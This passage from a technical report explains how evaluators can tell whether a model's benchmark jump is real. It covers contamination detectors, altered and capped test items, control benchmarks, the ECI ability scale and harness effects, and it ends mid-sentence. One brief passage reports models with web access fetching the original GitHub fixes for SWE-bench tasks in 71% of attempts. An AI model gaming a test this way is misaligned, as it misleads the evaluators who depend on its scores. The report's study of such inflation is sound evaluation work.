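Finally, they should calculate a confidence interval for the paired difference, which compares each item with its own altered version. If a model solves b items only in the original form and c only in the altered form, out of n, its drop is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

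√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose that, out of 200 items, a new model solves 30 only in the original form and 10 only in the altered form. Its score drops by 10 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 16. An old model solves 18 only in the original form and 10 only in the altered form, a drop of 4 points. The new model's drop is 6 points larger, but if the sampling errors in the two drops are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −2 to 14. The new model clearly did worse on the altered items, but there is no firm evidence that its score dropped more than the old model's.

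Producing many versions of each question helps less than it seems, because the versions are not independent. The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic come from only 100 templates, so Długosz and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole templates rather than single questions.

### Whether alteration removes the advantage

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 alteration methods directly. They took ten open models that showed no sign of contamination, trained them on the items of five benchmarks, and measured two things. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same mark in the original and altered forms. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same mark before and after contamination. These are some of their results for MMLU after a light dose of contamination:

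| Change | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Reordered options | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New recall question based on the old one | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Light changes preserved what the test measured but barely reduced the benefit of having seen it. Heavy changes reduced that benefit more but altered what the test measured, and no method did well at both preserving the test and reducing the benefit. Heavy rewording could also make the original answer wrong, as when it turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States.

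A check on a jump doesn't need strict fidelity, because individual items may become easier or harder as long as the altered set is harder by the same amount for both models. The resistance results matter more, because they mean that a contaminated model may keep most of its advantage after a light paraphrase. The sign of contamination disappeared when Zhang and colleagues reworded LiveCodeBench, but they also changed names and values. Sun and colleagues' results don't count against putting new numbers in a template, because that was not among the 20 methods.

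### What survives, what it costs and where it fails

A gain that survives on questions with new answers cannot come from memorised answers, but it can still come from practice on that type of question or from shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) found that models stayed well above chance on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even with every noun removed. The models were using clues that remained in the altered text, such as "not" in contradictions, rather than recalling MNLI items, which are old and widely copied. They showed the same pattern on newly written items in MNLI's style, and kept less of their performance on new items without these telltale words.

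Most of the cost of altering questions is expert time. MATH-Perturb needed one person to write each edit and another to check it. If the two spent an hour in total, at $60 an hour, each altered question would cost $60. By comparison, Sun and colleagues put the cost of the 448 original GPQA questions at more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Templates spread the cost over many versions, though Mirzadeh and colleagues still reviewed ten versions of each template by hand. Language models can write alterations cheaply, but in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* seven out of eight failed the audit.

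Some tests have no variants of known equal difficulty. A question about a fact has no numbers to change, and a question about a different fact may be much easier or harder. Remembering the answer is also part of what such a test measures. Nor is there another problem known to be as hard as a given famous theorem or open conjecture. In software tasks drawn from real projects, an evaluator can reword the bug report, but the model may still recognise the public code around the bug and remember the fix.

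## Looking for memorised test items in a model's outputs and probabilities

Contamination shows up indirectly as a lower score on new or altered questions. Evaluators can also look for the leaked items in the training data, or for traces of them in the model. Which tests they can run depends on their access. A developer can search its own training data. Outsiders with a copy of an open model can calculate the probability it assigns to a given text, while users of a commercial model often see only its answers.

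### Searching the training data

An overlap search looks for text that occurs in both the training data and the benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes a program that takes short sequences of text at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up in the benchmarks. When one matches, the program checks the sequences on either side and removes the document if enough of those match too.

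The search found complete test or validation sets, many of them in datasets that other groups had published for training. But such a search is easy to get wrong. The first version missed SQuAD, a reading test, because of a mistake in preparing the text.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, estimates that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Comparing those two models on MMLU would therefore mean comparing a contaminated model with a nearly clean one.

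A test item can share text with the training data without having leaked into it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared a large training collection with documents held out from it. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out scientific papers also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in held-out program code. An overlap search can also miss real leaks, because filters based on matching text remove few duplicates that have the same meaning but different wording.

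### Reading the model's probabilities

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely an existing text is under the model. Texts from the training data tend to score higher, but so do simple or predictable texts, so the raw score is a poor test of whether the model was trained on a text.

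Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and a memorised one contains fewer. Their score, called Min-K% Prob, is

(1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. They set k to 20. In a ten-token sentence, the score then depends on two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.004, the score is about −6.2. If they are 0.05 and 0.1, it is about −2.6, which makes it more likely that the model has seen the sentence.

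The method has no natural threshold, so the evaluator has to choose one, with no guarantee of how often it will wrongly flag a clean model. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem by testing the order of the items instead of their wording. The order of items in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the published file would assign its order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. A model trained on the file may have memorised the sequence.

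The evaluator joins the items into one long text in the published order, does the same for m random shuffles, and counts the number b of shuffles that the model finds likelier than the published order. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose the model assigns a higher probability to only one of 99 shuffles than to the published order. Then p is 2/100, and a clean model would produce a result that low 2% of the time. To reach much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into blocks. Within each block, they subtract the average log-probability of several shuffles from that of the published order. They then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

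They checked the method on a model they had deliberately trained on ten test sets. The method detected every set that appeared 10 or more times in the training data, with p-values of about one in 50 billion or less. It began to work reliably at about four copies and could not reliably detect a single copy.

Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination when they checked five existing models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a science benchmark, is borderline given the number of tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across languages, later used the same method on small versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma and flagged several multilingual benchmarks as possibly contaminated.

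A significant result is strong evidence that the test items were in the training data, as long as their original order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU had a built-in order. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the items were absent, because if they reached the training data one by one, or in a different order, there is no memorised sequence to find.

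### Asking the model

An evaluator who can see a model's outputs but not its probabilities can give it the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training. But a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it never saw the item.

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, which is a long random code, in the benchmark's files. Its main purpose is to let developers find and exclude those files, as *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, explains. It can also serve as a check for memorisation, since a model could recite such a code only if it had trained on text that contained it. That text may not have included the questions, though, and both uses fail if someone copies the questions without the code.

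OpenAI ran the most elaborate completion test so far on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real bug fixes in public software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for memorised material on every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID and description, the original human fix and the software tests. It had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply.

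After every turn, a judge model labelled how much new, task-specific information the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. The examples differ in strength, however:

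- Gemini received only a task's ID, and returned details of the description and the fix word for word, including the line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain except by memorisation.
- GPT-5.2 received an ID and a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the correct fix, including a second condition about a missing password that was not in the hint.
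- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment and the lines below it. But the fix deleted those lines, so every model sees them anyway when it takes the test. The quotation shows that Opus had memorised the old file, and is weaker evidence that it knew the fix.

OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the probe shows that exposure occurred but not how extensive it was. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. This makes it less likely that persistent questioning alone produced the results on SWE-bench Verified.

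### Scores that no honest model should reach

OpenAI first noticed the problem through 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. OpenAI considered these tasks almost impossible because their hidden tests required details missing from the task descriptions. In one, the tests required a new parameter named "edit_only", which the description did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1.

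A model can succeed on an ordinary test item through skill or memory. If skill cannot solve an item, success must come from memory, luck or cheating. Such items are especially useful for checking a jump, because greater skill cannot explain the new model's success on them.

The argument depends on the items being unsolvable. "Almost impossible" is the reviewers' judgement, and a programmer who knew later versions of Django might also have thought of "edit_only". GPT-5.2 may have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark. Even then, its score would overstate how well it can fix software whose later versions were not covered in its training data.

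*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) deliberately makes benchmark items unsolvable. Before publishing a benchmark, its makers change each question so that several answers are acceptable, then pick one at random as the official answer. For example, a question might tell the model to solve a mathematics problem and then either add or subtract 1. Even a perfect model can only guess which of the two answers is official. If each question has L equally likely answers, a model that hasn't seen the official ones can score at most 1/L on average, or 50% in this example.

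A score well above the cap means that the official answers have leaked. To allow for luck, Ishida and colleagues calculate the probability that a perfect but honest model would get at least x of n items right:

Σ C(n, i) (1/L)ⁱ (1 − 1/L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to n.

With 200 items and a 50% cap, the probability of scoring at least this high by chance first falls below 5% at 113 correct answers, so a score of 56.5% or more would count as a warning sign.

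In the experiments, open models trained on the capped items scored above the cap on a range of benchmarks, and larger models did so sooner. Scores also rose above the cap when repeated testing had fitted a model to a hidden test set. Three models each scored about 40% on a capped version of GSM8k. A program then tried many ways of combining them, receiving only the total score each time, until it found a combination that scored 56.5%.

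This check can miss a partial leak. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the original problems without memorised answers, which would give it about 30% on the capped version. If it has also memorised the official answers to 20% of the items, it will score about 44%. That is still under the cap, so the check won't flag the leak, but a reader who doubled the score to undo the cap would conclude that the model can solve 88% of the problems. The check is more sensitive for very strong models, since a perfect one with the same leak would score 60%, above the cap. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor with the true answers could look for partial leaks.

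Capping also makes scores noisier. For GSM8k, it raises the standard error of the estimated accuracy from about 1.1 points to 2.7. Capping an old benchmark does not reveal earlier leaks, because a model that memorised the original answers still has to guess which variant is official.

### How often the detectors are right

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average of 0.72 for Min-K%, but their test compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles about events from 2023 onwards. A detector could get a high AUC on this test just by distinguishing articles about recent events from older articles.

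Duan and colleagues removed this clue by taking both groups of texts from the same sources and period. They ran five detectors, including Min-K%, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except program code. They attribute the weak results to the large amount of training data, most of which a model sees only about once, and to the heavy overlap between texts inside and outside the training data.

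More computing power helps only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to learn how a text's probability changes when it is in the training data, but the AUC stayed under 0.7 in realistic conditions. Detection is more promising for whole benchmarks than for single items. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that detectors can work when they combine weak evidence from many documents.

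Leaks during reinforcement learning are even harder to detect. The model is rewarded for solving problems correctly rather than for reproducing a text, so the text's probability need not rise. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, added known test items to this stage and found that older detectors had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59. Their own method asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it differently. If the model's uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern both times, they take this as a sign that training has fixed it on one solution. This method had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another.

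In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) instead looked at how a model's internal activity changed when they blanked out key parts of a problem. Their AUC was 0.80 on one model, 0.63 on a second and 0.54 on a third. These figures may be too high because the problems outside the training data all came from AIME 2026, so they differed from the training problems in source and date as well as exposure. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

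Even the best of these results would be of limited use for judging single items. On that model, the detector caught 46% of the trained items and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If 20 items of a 200-item test had leaked, it would flag about 9 of them and about 9 of the 180 others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, also found that later reinforcement learning can weaken the traces of a leak while the inflated score remains. A detector's failure to find a leak is therefore poor evidence that a jump is real.

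### Exposure and inflation

A positive result is not enough to dismiss a jump either. Detectors look for signs that test items were in the training data, but a jump is false only if training on those items raised the score.

*Olmo 3* shows that leaked test items don't always raise scores. It compares two runs of the same training stage, one with the leaked text and one without it. All of GSM8k had leaked, yet the model did slightly better on it when trained without the leaked text. The report attributes this to the leaked problems having a different format from the test. Other scores, including those on SQuAD and the reading test DROP, fell substantially without the leaked text. Some of that decline may be due to less practice rather than the loss of memorised answers, because the filter also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's ordinary training examples.

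Score inflation can also fade and return. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added five copies of two test sets early in a training run of 25 billion tokens. Scores rose sharply, then fell to about the level of a clean model by the end of the run. After further training on clean examples, the contaminated models were ahead again, mostly by 2 to 4 percentage points. When that further training was reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of their lead was real ability. With enough copies, the inflation may never fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that answers repeated 144 times still raised scores after long further training.

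The number of copies of a test in the training data matters most when the model has to write out a full solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues from Stanford, the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere trained dozens of small models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They estimate that a single copy made the test solutions more probable than any amount of training on clean data could. But the models' scores hardly changed with up to about 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100.

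That jump came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero. The models had at most 344 million parameters and could not do competition mathematics, so the result does not show that a large model's gains would vanish in the same way.

The study also suggests an easy check, which is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can throw a model off a memorised solution, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution. The check needs testing on models that can also solve the problems without memorisation before anyone relies on it for leading models.

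Evaluators can estimate how much of a jump is inflation by removing the suspicious items and recalculating both models' scores, as Anthropic did with a memorisation filter for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a new model solves 400 of 500 items and an old one solves 340, a jump of 12 percentage points. A detector flags 100 items, and the new model solved 95 of them while the old one solved 75. On the other 400 items, the new model scores about 76% and the old one about 66%, so 10 of the 12 points remain.

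A comparison that excludes items suspected of leaking has to exclude the same ones for both models. *Gaperon* found that every model it tested tended to do better on the MMLU questions that had leaked into OLMo 2's data, perhaps because those questions are easier or had leaked to all of the models. Removing them from the new model's score alone would make a real jump look smaller. A jump can also still look too large after the removal, because a detector as good as the best one in Gwak and colleagues' experiments would miss more than half of the leaked items.

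## Comparing the jump across benchmarks

If a model has become better at a skill, it should also do better on other tests of that skill. A leak should raise only the score on the leaked test, and practice on one test's format should help mainly with that format. Evaluators can therefore give the old and new models a control benchmark that tests the same skill and see whether the gain carries over. This can reveal a problem that testing with new and private questions misses, because a model can improve on unseen questions without getting much better at the skill in general.

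### Test problems in other words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used Olmo 3, whose training data are public, to study soft contamination, which means training on semantic duplicates of test items. They define duplicates broadly to include training items that pose a more general version of the test problem or supply the key idea for solving it.

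The search covered all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program turned each passage and each test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the passages closest to each item. A language model then judged whether those passages were duplicates of the item, and a stronger model checked the ones it flagged.

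The search found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The Codeforces figure may be too low, because the search covered little of the early training data and the judge missed 30% of one type of duplicate when checked against human labels. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. It examined hundreds of pairs per item, so the result is reliable only if the stronger model caught most of those mistakes.

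Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the duplicates they had found against the filters that AI developers describe in their reports. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. A developer can therefore truthfully say it filtered out test items and still have trained on reworded versions of them.

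### Gains on questions the model never saw

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items in both halves. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Training items | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before | Control after |
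|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

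The MuSR items are long murder mysteries, each generated from a logical plan. The duplicates were new stories generated from the same plans, sometimes with irrelevant details changed. Training on these duplicates raised scores by 22 points on both seen and unseen mysteries. Training on non-duplicate passages with similar embeddings barely changed the score, so topic similarity alone does not explain the gain.

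The effect varied a lot. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, did not raise scores, and one version lowered them by almost 9 points. That experiment was also contaminated, because Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. On a test this hard, a model could improve a good deal without scoring higher. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

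The best control was HumanEval, which, like MBPP, asks for short programs. The model scored 55% on HumanEval before training on semantic duplicates of MBPP and 12 points higher afterward. The rise is only about twice its standard error, but it suggests that some of the gain on MBPP came from a broader improvement in programming.

The researchers also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that each MBPP item has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to 125 MuSR mysteries, so 500 of 10,000 training examples were duplicates. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's lead came from the clean version falling from 57% to 51%. The rate may also be too high for many benchmarks, because it comes from simple programming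 exercises, which are common online. The search found no duplicates of MuSR.

Even so, the experiments show that scores on held-out items from the same benchmark can also be inflated. Suppose MuSR's creators had kept half of the mysteries private, and a developer had trained a model on reworded versions of the public half. The model would score about 88% on both halves. Someone checking for a drop on the private items would find none and wrongly conclude that the model had become 22 points better at reasoning. Newly written mysteries in the same style could mislead in the same way. The model would be better at MuSR mysteries, but it might show no gain on a different kind of reasoning test.

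### Choosing a control benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. The control also needs to leave room for the score to rise. Ideally, different people wrote it from different source material, and it uses a different format and grader, so that one leak or loophole is unlikely to affect both tests.

The size of the gain to expect on the control is harder to predict. A 20-point gain on one benchmark may represent the same improvement as a 47-point gain on another, so a smaller gain on the control does not by itself suggest that the jump is an artifact. Evaluators need a common scale to compare the two gains.

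### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The ECI provides such a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model m an ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, a stretched S that levels off near 0% and 100%. The model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises between the two extremes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

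A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, skipping any missing scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works despite these gaps because many models have taken several of the same tests, which links the rest. Only differences between ability and difficulty matter in the formula, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses a Bayesian version of the method that also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

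A small example shows how the method copes with missing scores. Two models have taken some of three benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 50% | Not tested |
| New model | Not tested | 73% | 50% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, set every slope to 0.1 and the old model's ability to 145. Turning the formula around gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

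where p is the score. A score of 50% means that the model's ability equals the difficulty, 62% puts it about 5 points above, and 73% puts it about 10 points above.

The old model scored 50% on the medium benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals the model's ability, 145. The easy benchmark is 5 points lower, at 140. The new model is 10 points above the medium benchmark, at 155, and it scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 155. The new model appears to be 10 points more able than the old one, though they have only one test in common. The formula also predicts scores for the tests each model didn't take. The old model would score 27% on the hard benchmark, and the new model would score 82% on the easy one.

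Suppose evaluators run these two tests and get 38% and 73% instead. Measured in ability, the jump is 5 points on the easy benchmark (from 62% to 73%), 10 on the medium one (from 50% to 73%) and 5 on the hard one (from 38% to 50%). The jump on the medium benchmark is twice as large as the others, as could happen if its items had leaked to the new model. Fitting all six scores together gives a jump of about 7 points, so if a leak did cause the extra gain, the index still includes part of it.

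### Looking for a bend in the trend

The last step is to plot ability against release date and see whether the gain exceeds the earlier trend. Ho and colleagues did this using only models that set a new record. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, let the program choose the breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They planned to count a ratio of at least 2 as an acceleration. In the real data, they found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a ratio of 1.95.

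The method raises many false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the noisiest conditions or with unhelpful observation periods. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to decide what to investigate further.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies a similar measure, the slope ratio, to the company's own version of the index. Anthropic picks the breakpoint by hand, and the choice can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose record-setting models appear every three months and each scores 3 points above the last, a trend of 12 points a year, until the newest scores 6 points above its predecessor. With the breakpoint at the predecessor, the later slope is 24 points a year and the ratio is 2. With the breakpoint one model earlier, the later slope is 18 points a year and the ratio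 is 1.5. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 for Mythos Preview.

Reporting how far the new model is above the old line can be clearer. In the example, it is 3 points above, which is three months of progress at the earlier pace. This also makes later models easier to compare. According to Anthropic figures quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the later model Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend, but the slope ratio did not change because Opus 4.7 did not set a record.

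### Where the index can mislead

Adding benchmarks doesn't always add independent evidence. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. In the example above, adding a near-copy of the medium benchmark with the same leak would raise the estimated jump from about 7 points to 7.5. The usual error bars may not reveal a flaw that benchmarks share. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. If many benchmarks share a flaw, most of the flawed ones remain in every refit.

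The index's estimates are also least certain for the most capable models, because most of their scores are close to the maximum, where benchmarks are less sensitive. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left large error bars. New, harder benchmarks help, but their difficulty is uncertain until some models do well on them.

Missing scores are harmless only if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the result, and developers choose which results to publish. In the example, the new model's two published scores suggested a jump of 10 points, but adding the missing tests reduced it to about 7. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the problem and says Epoch AI reduces it by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. The original method had another upward bias because Ho and colleagues kept the highest score when a model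 had several on the same benchmark from different setups.

Developers' attention to particular benchmarks could inflate the index. To test this, the study estimated models' abilities separately from 9 recent benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores and from 10 on which they had not. The first group gave estimates that were 0.12 units higher on average, on a scale where the leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large. This is mildly reassuring about models in general, but an average over many models cannot rule out inflation in any one of them.

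### Real gains that are narrow

A model can really improve at one skill and not at others. A control benchmark that tests a different skill would then show no gain, just as it would if the test questions had leaked. A broad index may hardly change either. If a model improved by 20 points on 4 of 40 equally weighted benchmarks and stayed the same on the rest, its index score would rise by only 2 points.

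Models are normally better at some skills than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google concentrate on different skills.

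One solution is an index for a single field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that field. This index can show a sudden jump in mathematics, for example, but not whether mathematics is improving faster than other skills over the long run, because the method scales every field to the same overall pace.

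The general index had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a large improvement in hacking could have left it nearly unchanged. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to cover cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the cybersecurity index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the difference between the two models became clear only after harder tests came out.

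Evaluators can look at what the improved benchmarks have in common to tell a narrow gain from an artifact. If the model does better on several tests of one skill, written by different people in different formats, the gain is probably real. An artifact is more likely if the tests measure different skills but share a format or a source. With only one good test of the skill, evaluators cannot distinguish a narrow gain from a leak by comparing benchmarks, and have to rely on other checks, such as testing the model on altered items or searching for cheating.

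## Re-running the test with other prompts, tools and budgets

A new model can score higher on several benchmarks at once because its developer tested it in a better setup on all of them. To check for this, evaluators rerun the old and new models with the same prompts, tools and budgets, then vary these and see whether the gain remains.

Outsiders who re-run a test can check both the developer's honesty and the robustness of the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes replication, in which an assessor repeats the developer's own procedure, from robustness assessments, in which the assessor chooses the methods. A score that can be replicated may still drop when the methods change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that xAI's Grok 4 scored 72% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified in xAI's own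 harness but 58.6% in SWE-agent, a public one. xAI's figure may be honest, but it does not reliably predict the score people will get with another harness.

### How much each setting can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of elicitation, estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to match the gain from each technique. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times on many benchmarks. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best was equivalent to more than 26 times on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the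 compute of the original training. The estimates come from other people's experiments on models much weaker than today's, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one.

Prompts that include worked examples can change the gap between two models. On tau-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one such setup tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But with only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, a gap can triple by going from one task to three. Tools can have much larger effects, sometimes because they let a model look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, had to discard their early runs on SWE-bench Verified because DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

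Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often matters more than which leading model is used. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

Most such figures come from single runs, though, and Liu and Han point out that ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. But one harness, OpenCode,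 scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than one of the others on the hard tasks.

Two other studies found that changing the harness had small effects on results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in Codex had a significantly longer time horizon than it did in METR's harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and found that the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in results and the harness 0.3%. The harness had a larger effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

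Harnesses may have mattered more for weaker models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Opus comparison covers fewer harnesses, which would also narrow the range. For recent models, a new harness alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point jump on these programming tests, but it could explain a jump of 5 or 10 points.

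**Token budget.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models from three generations in one shared harness, with far larger budgets than usual. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report these average gains:

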